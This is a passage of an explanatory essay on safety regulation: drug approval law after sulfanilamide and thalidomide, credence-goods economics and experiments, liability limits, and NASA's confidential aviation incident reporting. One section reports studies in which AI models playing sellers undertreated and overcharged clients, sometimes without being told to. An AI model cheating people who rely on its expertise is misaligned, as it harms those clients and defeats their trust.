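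Regulators later left many of these checks to manufacturers' own staff. This arrangement, called delegated certification, drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Certification also depends on the design staying the same until someone approves a change. AI developers change their systems so often that, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

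### Who has to prove that a drug is safe

Engineers could calculate the stress on a boiler or a wing, but nobody could work out from a drug's formula what it would do to a patient. Under the American drug law of 1906, a company could sell a new drug without testing it, and the government could act only afterwards, if it found a legal fault. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

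The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug. Companies did not have to prove that the drug worked, but the FDA found this hard to ignore when judging safety, because a dangerous drug may be worth taking if it saves the patient's life. David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who pointed out that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market.

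Thalidomide, a sedative, was already on sale in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and in 1962 the company withdrew its unapproved application. But the drug still reached American patients, because companies could hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, who did not have to be told that the drug was experimental. Ten women who took tablets from American sources early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

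Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now needed permission to test a drug on people, and the subjects had to consent. Companies could no longer sell a drug merely because the FDA had not ruled on it in time. They also had to show that it worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Applications grew much longer. One manufacturer submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

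Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. That requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier hearings on expensive drugs of doubtful value. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the full 1962 rules would have let thalidomide through. Animal testing could easily have missed the danger, since rats and mice are largely resistant to the drug's effect on embryos. But the new controls on experimental use would probably have reduced the number of Americans exposed to it.

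### How a trial can judge a drug that nobody understands

A controlled trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis of the lungs. Nobody yet knew how the drug killed bacteria. The researchers used random numbers in sealed envelopes to assign 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. This kept doctors from steering healthier patients towards the drug, and meant that any differences between the groups that might affect survival, including ones nobody had thought of, were due to chance. The specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know who had received the drug.

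After six months, 4 patients in the streptomycin group had died, compared with 14 in the other group. If streptomycin had made no difference, the same 18 people would have died anyway, and the envelopes would only have determined which group they were in. Chance would put four or fewer of them in the streptomycin group only about 0.6% of the time. A regulator can follow this reasoning without knowing any microbiology. A single patient could not make this comparison herself.

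The regulator must still judge whether the trial measured the right outcome for long enough. Many patients' bacteria became resistant to streptomycin, and after five years 32 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 35 of the 52 not given it. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of n patients suffers a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug without harm therefore cannot rule out a side effect that affects one person in a thousand.

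### Peltzman and the cost of the 1962 law

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a chemical never sold before between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used this equation:

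n(t) = a + bX + cP − kN(t−1)

Here n(t) is the number of new chemicals introduced in year t. X and P measure recent prescriptions and spending on doctors, which companies might use to predict demand, and N(t−1) is the number of new chemicals already introduced. Peltzman fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and then applied it to later years. It predicted 41 new chemicals a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

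Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law had kept out good drugs along with bad ones, at a net cost to patients equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases. He reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had experience of it, but he found little sign that they had done so even before 1962. Expert ratings also suggested that only about 10% of new chemicals were ineffective, and Grabowski (1976), in *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, notes that this share hardly changed after the law.

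Peltzman's method could not separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that companies might have been running out of easy discoveries, or that thalidomide might have made them more cautious even without a new law. They compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. From such comparisons, they estimated that the law had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise in costs. This supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced innovation, but not his claim that it explained the whole decline.

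The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But Grabowski found four FDA counts of important drugs that differed widely, ranging from 4 to 21 for 1959.

Sales are also a doubtful test of whether a drug works. When Peltzman testified before the Senate in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected to letting the market judge scientific value. Peltzman answered that if a drug was a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. But many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor may go on prescribing a useless drug for years. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, calls new drugs credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. It argues that without a referee, cheap, poor trials would drive out good ones. When the FDA re-examined more than 3,000 products that had come to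 market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30% of them ineffective. Many were mixtures of older drugs, which Peltzman's 10% did not include, but the result suggests that doctors had been slow to notice when drugs did not work.

Peltzman's 1973 estimate also left out safety. British patients gained from getting some drugs earlier. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. But when senators demanded examples of valuable drugs that Americans were missing, Peltzman's examples included practolol, a British heart drug. Doctors soon discovered that it could cause blindness and severe scarring in the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

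FDA officials had more to fear from approving a harmful drug like practolol than from delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify than the people who die waiting for a good one. Seidman quotes the FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, who said that congressional hearings had often criticised the agency for approving a drug, but he could not find any that had investigated a failure to approve one.

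## How economists explained and tested markets for expert services, from 1963

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1963) explained in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* why patients often learn very little from experience about whether a treatment works. A patient may have a given serious illness only once, so she cannot learn by repetition as a shopper who buys bread hundreds of times can. Recovery is also hard to predict, so she can learn little about the treatment from one good or bad result. These limits matter for Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law, made ten years later, which assumed that doctors and patients would learn from experience which drugs were useless.

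Arrow used this to explain customs that would be strange in other trades. Doctors did not advertise or openly compete on price, and people expected them to give advice without regard to their own income. A patient who cannot inspect the treatment has to rely on the doctor's sense of obligation, so in Arrow's view she is buying that too. His argument explains why patients would want such norms, but it doesn't show whether doctors follow them. The custom against price competition also benefits doctors who would rather not compete.

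George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market could collapse simply because buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. He used the example of used cars, given here with slightly different numbers. Suppose each car is worth between nothing and $2,000 to its owner, with all values equally common, and 50 percent more to a buyer. Every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price. If it is $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners, and therefore $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth only about $560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

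In their 1973 article on credence goods, Darby and Karni asked how much cheating would survive in a competitive market. Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who cannot change the cars they own, a mechanic can choose what work to do on a client's car. Recommending an unnecessary repair earns him more today, but he may lose the client if she finds out. He has more reason to cheat when his staff are idle and less when he depends on returning clients. Because finding out is expensive and sometimes impossible, competition alone would not eliminate fraud.

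Akerlof had mentioned licensing as one way to keep a market from collapsing. Hayne Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, worked out when a minimum standard would help. To illustrate with Akerlof's cars, suppose the government bans the sale of the third that are worth less than $667 to their owners. The rest are worth about $1,333 on average to their owners and $2,000 to buyers. Buyers will therefore pay $2,000, enough for every remaining owner to sell, and the market no longer collapses.

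The owners of the best cars would prefer a stricter ban. If the law allowed only cars worth at least $1,600 to their owners, buyers would pay up to $2,700. But the ban would keep four-fifths of the cars off the market, including many that buyers would have been glad to have. Leland's warning about professions that set their own standards rests on similar reasoning. He concluded that standards do the most good where buyers care a lot about quality, get little from poor service, and would mostly keep buying at higher prices, and where better quality is cheap to provide. Midwifery in 1900 fits this description well, since washing hands cost very little.

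### Three ways to cheat a client

A minimum standard keeps out mechanics who cannot do the work, but a skilled one can still cheat. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck and Kerschbamer, with Matthias Sutter, set out his choices in a simple model. In car-repair terms, the fault is equally likely to be minor or major, and only the mechanic can tell which. A minor repair costs him 2 points and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs him 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 points to its owner. If she does not hire him, each of them gets 1.6 points.

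The mechanic can cheat the customer in three ways. Undertreatment means doing a minor repair when she needs a major one, which leaves her with a bill and a broken car. Overtreatment means doing a major repair when a minor one would have been enough. Overcharging means doing a minor repair and billing her for a major one.

Suppose the mechanic charges 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. If he is honest, he and the owner each gain 3 on average. If he is selfish and nothing restrains him, he always does the minor repair and bills for the major one, which earns him 8 − 2 = 6. The owner gets 10 − 8 = 2 if the fault was minor and −8 if it was major. Her average is −3, so she should not hire him. A lower price does not help, because the most she would pay a mechanic she expects to cheat is 3, in whole points. That would leave him with 1, which is less than he gets by turning her away. They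 therefore make no deal, though both would have gained from one if she could have trusted him.

Now suppose the mechanic is liable, so he has to fix the car. If the fault is major, he does the major repair and earns 2. If it is minor, he does the minor repair, bills for the major one and earns 6. He has no reason to overtreat, because the major repair would cost him 4 more and bring in nothing extra. The owner always pays 8 for a working car, so she gains 2 and hires him. The overcharging costs her money but wastes nothing.

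Verifiability means that the owner can see which repair he did, though not whether she needed it, and that he has to charge the matching price. At prices of 6 and 8, he earns 4 from a minor repair and only 2 from a major one, so he always does the minor repair and her average payoff is −1. If he instead charges 10 for the major repair, he earns 4 either way and has no reason to do the wrong one. She then gets 4 from a minor repair and nothing from a major one, an average of 2, so she hires him.

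In theory, then, verifiability works as well as liability. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's (2020) survey of the field, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) went further, showing that prices alone could prevent fraud if a few assumptions held. Most earlier explanations of fraud amounted to dropping one of those assumptions.

### How 936 students played the game

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the model on 936 undergraduates, who earned an average of €14 in sessions of about an hour and a half. They played in groups of four sellers and four clients for 16 rounds, with the costs and values given above. The 16 versions of the game covered every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. With reputation, clients could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, they could choose among the four sellers instead of being assigned one.

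In the four versions without reputation or competition, the results were as follows:

| Safeguard | Clients who traded | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 2% | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 5% | Impossible | 16% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 3% | Impossible | 81% |

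The market without safeguards shrank but did not collapse, partly because some sellers were more honest than the model assumed. There, 27% of sellers gave every client the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Even so, clients were too trusting, earning an average of 1.0 point a round when they could have earned 1.6 by never trading.

Verifiability failed because sellers hardly ever set prices that would have kept them honest. Only about 4% of their price pairs gave them the same profit from either treatment. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which splits the gains equally if the seller is honest but rewards him for undertreating. Sellers often misbehaved even when they had no financial reason to. With prices of 4 and 8, they earned 2 points from either treatment, yet they gave the major treatment to 38% of clients with a minor problem, leaving those clients with 2 points instead of 6. Dulleck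 and Kerschbamer suspect that some sellers disliked earning less than their clients. They also acknowledge that the result undermines advice they had once endorsed, to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk.

Reputation increased trade from 45% to 63% when there was no other safeguard, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Competition increased trade to 73% and cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4. Yet sellers undertreated 73% of the clients who needed the major treatment, and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Adding both reputation and competition to verifiability raised the share of gains achieved to 46%, still far below what liability achieved alone. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that reputation worked much better for experience goods, where buyers always notice when they have been cheated.

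The experiment's impressive result for liability shows how much good it could do if it were fully enforced. The software prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone, so no client had to sue, prove what had gone wrong or wait for her money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a court, by contrast, may be unable to tell whether a patient is still in pain, and that the outcome may depend on how she behaved after the treatment. Clients also paid more for the protection, with an average price of 7.8 compared with 7.1.

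Overtreatment was rare among the students in the laboratory, but in medicine it appears to be a bigger problem than undertreatment. One reason is that doctors usually don't set their own fees, and those fees may reward the bigger operation. Insured patients also have less reason to object to the cost. And the students always knew exactly what was wrong with their clients, while a doctor who is unsure, and who could be sued for doing too little, has a reason to do too much. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) notes that economic theory usually attributes bad results to fraud, although poor diagnosis is another cause.

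### Test customers

Researchers studying real sellers have to know what the client needs, even though the client does not. They can do this by sending the sellers customers whose needs the researchers have already established.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent people on taxi rides in Athens posing as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. Drivers took significantly longer detours, a form of overtreatment, with passengers who seemed not to know the city. When passengers also seemed not to know how fares worked, drivers were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill. Whether passengers looked rich made no difference, so drivers apparently responded to how much passengers could check rather than to their wealth.

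In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some taxi passengers mention that their employer would cover the fare. Drivers were more likely to overcharge these passengers. The study used 400 rides, according to Riley (2017) in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers*.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) found a larger effect among Austrian computer repair shops. They brought in computers with a broken memory module, which is cheap to replace. The average bill was about €70 when the customer said nothing about insurance and about €129 when she said an insurer would pay. Most of the difference came from shops replacing parts that still worked and billing for more hours than they had worked. An earlier experiment with environmental auditors in India tested whether changing who pays experts can make them more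 honest.

Medical needs are harder to establish. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient with a spot of early decay that did not need a filling to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter of the dentists recommended treatment anyway. Some may honestly have disagreed with the researchers about the tooth. But dentists with free appointments recommended treatment more often, consistent with Darby and Karni's argument about idle staff, and a dentist's schedule has no bearing on whether a tooth needs treatment. Dentists also recommended treatment less often when the patient appeared to be of higher social status.

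Some evidence suggests that reputation works better outside the laboratory. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved the service customers received, but letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. In the 2011 game, a seller who cheated one client could still look honest to the other three. With public ratings, people he has never met can learn that he cheats, but only if his customers notice the cheating.

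### AI sellers and AI clients

Erlei also had people in the United States play the same game with an AI system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the seller. He instructed it to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. Without safeguards, it undertreated and overcharged whenever it could. Only about 30% of human sellers planned to cheat any of their four clients. The humans had a financial reason to cheat but were not told to be selfish, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI system. But in separate simulations, it also cheated frequently when Erlei gave it no goal.

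Clients knew when they were dealing with an AI system, and they were warier of it. Without safeguards, 66% hired a human seller, compared with 44% to 50% who hired an AI one. When the human seller or the AI system's owner was liable for putting things right, about 78% of clients hired each kind.

In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its aim. When clients could see which aim each seller had chosen, the share of clients who hired anyone rose from 66% to 80% without other safeguards. The share of sellers who chose a model with a selfish aim fell from 53% to 11%, and most of them switched to models that aimed to maximise the joint gains of seller and client. But these clients could believe what they read because Erlei wrote the instructions himself. A real client would have to trust the company or rely on somebody who could inspect the system.

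In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play both sellers and clients. In one-off deals without safeguards, sellers with no stated aim always planned to cheat, and clients never hired them. When sellers were liable, clients always hired them. When the game lasted 16 rounds, nearly all the clients began trading once prices had fallen, although most sellers went on cheating. The students in the 2011 experiment had learned faster. Only 32% of them traded in the round after a bad experience, compared with 57% after a good one.

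Letting the AI clients recognise individual sellers had inconsistent effects. It raised a group's income from about 15 points a round to about 20 when the sellers had no stated aim, but cut it from about 15 to about 10 when the sellers had instructions to be selfish. Instructions to care about fairness or joint gains reduced undertreatment far more than reputation or verifiability did. Each of the two studies relied mainly on a single model instructed to pretend to be a participant in an experiment, so they are better evidence that instructions can change a model's honesty than that a particular AI adviser would cheat a real customer.

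AI companies could also overcharge their own customers. Many bill by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word or part of one, and a customer who sees only the finished text cannot tell how many tokens the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The example does not show that any company has done this.

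### Harms too large to pay for

Experiments with students in a laboratory and customers with broken computers can show how experts behave when mistakes are common and do little harm, but they reveal less about rare catastrophes. Half of the clients in the 2011 game had a major problem, so a seller who always undertreated was almost certain to fail a regular client within 16 rounds. If only one job in a thousand needed the expensive treatment, the client would notice nothing wrong in 16 jobs about 98% of the time. She would have no reason to avoid the seller, who could build an excellent reputation. Researchers also cannot plant a fault in a nuclear reactor to see whether anyone repairs it.

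Liability also works differently when the harm is very large. In the game, a liable seller had to do the job properly. In real life, he usually has to pay afterwards, and he cannot pay more than he has. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent an accident that has probability p and would cause harm H. The precaution is worthwhile for society if C is less than p × H. But a firm with assets A, if it cares only about money, will take it only if:

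C < p × min(H, A)

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion could spend $5 million to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $10 billion in harm. The precaution would prevent an average of $10 million in harm, twice its cost. But the firm can lose only the $1 billion it has, so the precaution saves it an average of just $1 million, and it does better to take the risk. The American steamboat law of 1838 had a similar weakness, since many owners had no money to pay the victims of an explosion.

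A government can require firms to carry insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to inspect them, as the Hartford company inspected boilers. But insurers limit how much they will pay, and they have little experience to help them price a disaster that has never happened. A government can instead require the precaution itself and check it before anyone is hurt, as with the pressure tests of 1852. This does not depend on how much the firm could pay, but somebody has to know which precaution to require.

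## Confidential incident reporting in aviation, from 1974

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was carrying 92 people to Washington. High crosswinds had stopped landings at National Airport, so the captain diverted to Dulles. The aircraft was 44 miles from Dulles when a controller cleared it to approach the runway, without mentioning a minimum altitude. The captain concluded that he could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. On the way down he noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route, but he and his crew decided that the clearance overrode it. About two minutes later they flew into a cloud-covered mountain in Virginia, and everyone on board died.

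The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend, but it also found that pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other's duties. The pilots expected the controller to tell them about any altitude limit, while the controller assumed they were navigating for themselves and would look up the limit.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised their mistake only after landing. The crew reported it through a new United programme that let pilots report mistakes anonymously and without risking punishment by the company. United then sent all its pilots a notice reminding them to check the minimum altitudes on their charts. But as NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts, United had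 no way to share the warning with other airlines.

According to the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs the controllers, had also heard about the problem. United contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles, and the airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future wait until an aircraft was about 30 nautical miles out before clearing it for this approach, and would watch it on radar if they had time. The FAA had also known for years that pilots and controllers interpreted such clearances differently. In December 1970 it issued a notice telling controllers to take more care, but cancelled it six months later. A shared reporting system might have warned TWA's pilots, but the FAA already had enough information to fix the procedure.

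### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA could fine a pilot or suspend the certificate he needed to work. A pilot who reported his own mistake might therefore give the FAA evidence it would never have found by itself.

In May 1975 the FAA started a reporting programme and promised not to discipline people who reported an incident within five days, unless it involved an accident, a crime, reckless flying or gross negligence. A pilot who thought he had made an honest mistake could not be sure that an FAA official would agree. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the programme, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon showed misgivings about letting the enforcement agency collect such sensitive information.

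The FAA asked the space agency NASA to take over. NASA also did aviation research, wanted data on human error, and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid most of the cost. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the project, 1,464 reports arrived in the first quarter.

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection for people who report. "Use immunity" means the FAA cannot use the report as evidence against them. "Transactional immunity" means they escape the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. He thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. The FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979 after a dispute over whether it was needed. Reynard believed the broader version would eventually have ended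 the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

### One report, from the cockpit to the database

Suppose an airline's first officer mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below her assigned altitude. She notices, climbs back and lands safely. That evening she spends half an hour filling in NASA's online form, explaining what she heard and why she thinks she misheard it.

A pilot who makes a mistake has 10 days to send NASA the report form, counted from the mistake or from when she should have become aware of it. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar, it can still record a violation. But according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her certificate if the violation was inadvertent and it has not found her in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not apply if the event involved a crime or an accident,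 or showed that she was not competent to fly. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Justice Department without removing the names.

Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read her report within five working days. One may phone her to ask, for instance, whether another aircraft had a similar call sign. They cannot phone the controller to check her story, because NASA forbids its staff to verify reports with other people. The recipient of an alert therefore learns only that somebody has described a hazard.

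NASA then sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and the date, which she can show the FAA as proof that she reported in time. The analysts delete anything that could identify her, her airline or her aircraft, and they destroy the original, so NASA no longer has a name to disclose.

If the captain also sent a report, the analysts combine the two. If they think the same thing could happen to other crews, they send an alert to the FAA, an airport or anyone else who might be able to fix the problem. They also publish some reports in a public database and in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, where other pilots can read about the mistake.

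The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it usually received more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million. It received 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. Most reports now arrive through employers. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own programmes. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

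The number of alerts has not risen with the number of reports. NASA issued 130 alerts in the first quarter of operation, about 43 a month and one for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36, about one for every 250 reports. Two possible explanations fit these totals. Many modern reports may describe hazards that are already well known, or the analysts may have less time to spend on each report.

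### Investigating accidents

Voluntary reporting is not enough after a crash, because the people who know most may be dead, and the survivors and companies involved may have good reasons to say little. The NTSB can therefore enter the crash site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, examine company records and compel witnesses to testify.

It also needs to be able to criticise the regulator. The board was originally attached to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in April 1975, while it was investigating Flight 514. In the report it adopted that November, the board listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion over approach clearances as a contributing factor in the crash.

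The board still depends on the companies it investigates. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to supply specialists because they often know the aircraft best, although they may also want someone else to be blamed. It excludes their lawyers and insurers from the investigation, and its own members determine the probable cause.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days, but may refuse them. The board made 14 recommendations after the Flight 514 accident. The FAA's history of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, lists the measures that followed. They included new rules requiring controllers to state altitude limits, and a requirement that airliners carry equipment to warn pilots when they were about to hit the ground.

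Under American law, people suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, but they can use many of the facts its investigators collected. The board can therefore name a probable cause without deciding who has to pay. The fear of being sued remains, however, and Reynard warns that surviving crew members may be unwilling to admit a mistake because of the possible consequences.

### Airline programmes and automatic monitoring

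Many American airlines now have their own reporting programmes, under agreements with the FAA and usually with a union. A committee with a member from each party reviews the reports and decides whether the FAA will forgo penalties and how to prevent the event from happening again. The FAA's guidance on these programmes, *AC 120-66C* (2020), lets the committee accept late reports.

These programmes reveal a great deal that the authorities would otherwise miss. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an association of charter and private operators, sent in 760 reports about 432 events in the first half of 2026. The foundation (2026) classed 703 of the reports as "sole-source", meaning that the FAA had no other evidence of the events. But NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad. If a company doesn't share useful reports, other airlines can't learn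 from them, which was TWA's position in 1974.

Flight-data monitoring lets airlines find events that crews do not report. Software searches the recordings from every flight for signs of trouble, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute close to the runway. Often only a pilot whom the union trusts can identify the crew and ask them what happened, while managers see the totals. American airlines monitor flight data voluntarily, but the EU requires monitoring for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes.

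Suppose the recordings show 200 descents that were too fast, and crews reported 50 of them. The airline then knows that its pilots report about a quarter of such events. Pilots also have more reason to report a bad approach if they know the software will detect it. But monitoring finds only the events the software is programmed to detect, and it rarely explains them. The flight recorder on TWA 514 showed that the aircraft descended too early, but only the cockpit voice recording showed that the captain had seen the right altitude and persuaded himself to disregard it.

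The EU went further in 2014 with Regulation 376/2014, which made many reports compulsory. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed types of dangerous event within 72 hours, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. They can report anything else voluntarily. Employers must analyse the reports and act on the risks they find, and national authorities put the reports, without names, into a shared European database. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes they report, except for wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk, but national criminal law still applies.

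An authority cannot enforce compulsory reporting for events it never hears about. Reynard expected compulsory systems to collect more reports, but of lower quality, because people who distrust the recipient can fill in the form and leave out the part that matters. When he wrote, more than 70% of the reports NASA had received included an admission of human error.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

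Some of NASA's alerts led to corrections. In 2023 it passed on a complaint about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather, and move it closer to the runway. The same year, an alert led the FAA to discover that its charts for pilots and for controllers showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. A pilot could have turned one way while the controller expected the other. The FAA said it would correct the charts.

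NASA also claims a part in much larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, collision-avoidance equipment, and training that teaches crew members to question a captain's decisions. The reports may well have helped, but each of these changes also followed crashes that had made the problem obvious, so the FAA would have had strong reasons to act even without NASA's system.

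It would be natural to look for the system's effect in the reports themselves, but their number depends on three things:

R = N × p × q

The number of reports depends on the number of flights, the chance that something reportable happens on a flight, and the chance that somebody reports it. Safety depends on the second of these, but a change in any of them can change the number of reports. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656. Airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so the fall is very weak evidence about how safe each flight was.

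The charter operators faced a similar puzzle in 2025, when their monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. If the number of flights and the pilots' reporting habits had stayed the same, this would mean 30% fewer incidents. But the same drop would occur if the number of incidents had not changed and pilots had gone from reporting 60% of them to 42%. The foundation gave winter weather, safer flying and lower participation as possible explanations. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) suggests that lower participation might be the most likely, because reports through other channels had remained high.

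The promise of protection probably also biases which incidents pilots report. A pilot has the most to gain from reporting when a controller may have seen her mistake, so altitude errors are likely to be over-represented compared with lapses such as falling asleep over the Atlantic. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an encyclopedia entry, says people have often wrongly treated NASA's reports as valid statistics.

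NASA once tried to measure how often particular problems occurred by surveying pilots about their experiences. When researchers choose whom to ask, the results depend much less on who volunteers a report. NASA hoped to repeat the survey indefinitely, but according to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's auditors, the project never met its goals and NASA curtailed it in January 2007.

Accident rates are more reliable than reports because an airliner crash is hard to hide. The rates improved greatly, but aircraft improved over the same period. The FAA reports that crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, as TWA 514 did, fell from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, and it partly credits ground-warning equipment. The FAA required the first version of that equipment within months of starting its reporting programme. Around the same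 time, it changed the instructions that controllers gave and installed software to warn them when an aircraft strayed from its altitude. The reporting programme covered the whole United States at once, so there is no group of American airlines without it for comparison.

Other countries set up similar systems later, including Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Comparing these countries, as researchers compared the states that licensed midwives in different years, would be very hard because most countries have too few airline crashes in a decade to show a trend. Their airlines also fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault that an American pilot reports may be repaired in Brazil too.

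Reynard conceded that "it is impossible to document a non-event", but thought it reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives. He was probably right, given how many hazards it has helped to remove. But nobody has a sound estimate of how many accidents it prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable.

### What the system relied on

Pilots are exposed to the dangers they report, and Reynard notes that they are "usually the first at the scene of aircraft accidents". A pilot who reports a misleading chart may have to use it again next week, so she has a reason to report it besides avoiding a penalty. Nurses and surgeons, who were later asked to report their mistakes in much the same way, seldom face the danger themselves.

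The system also works because flights resemble one another. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, using the same charts and radio phrases. The United crew's mistake was worth knowing about because another crew was likely to repeat it, as TWA's did six weeks later. Reports about AI systems may be harder to learn from, since companies replace their models often.

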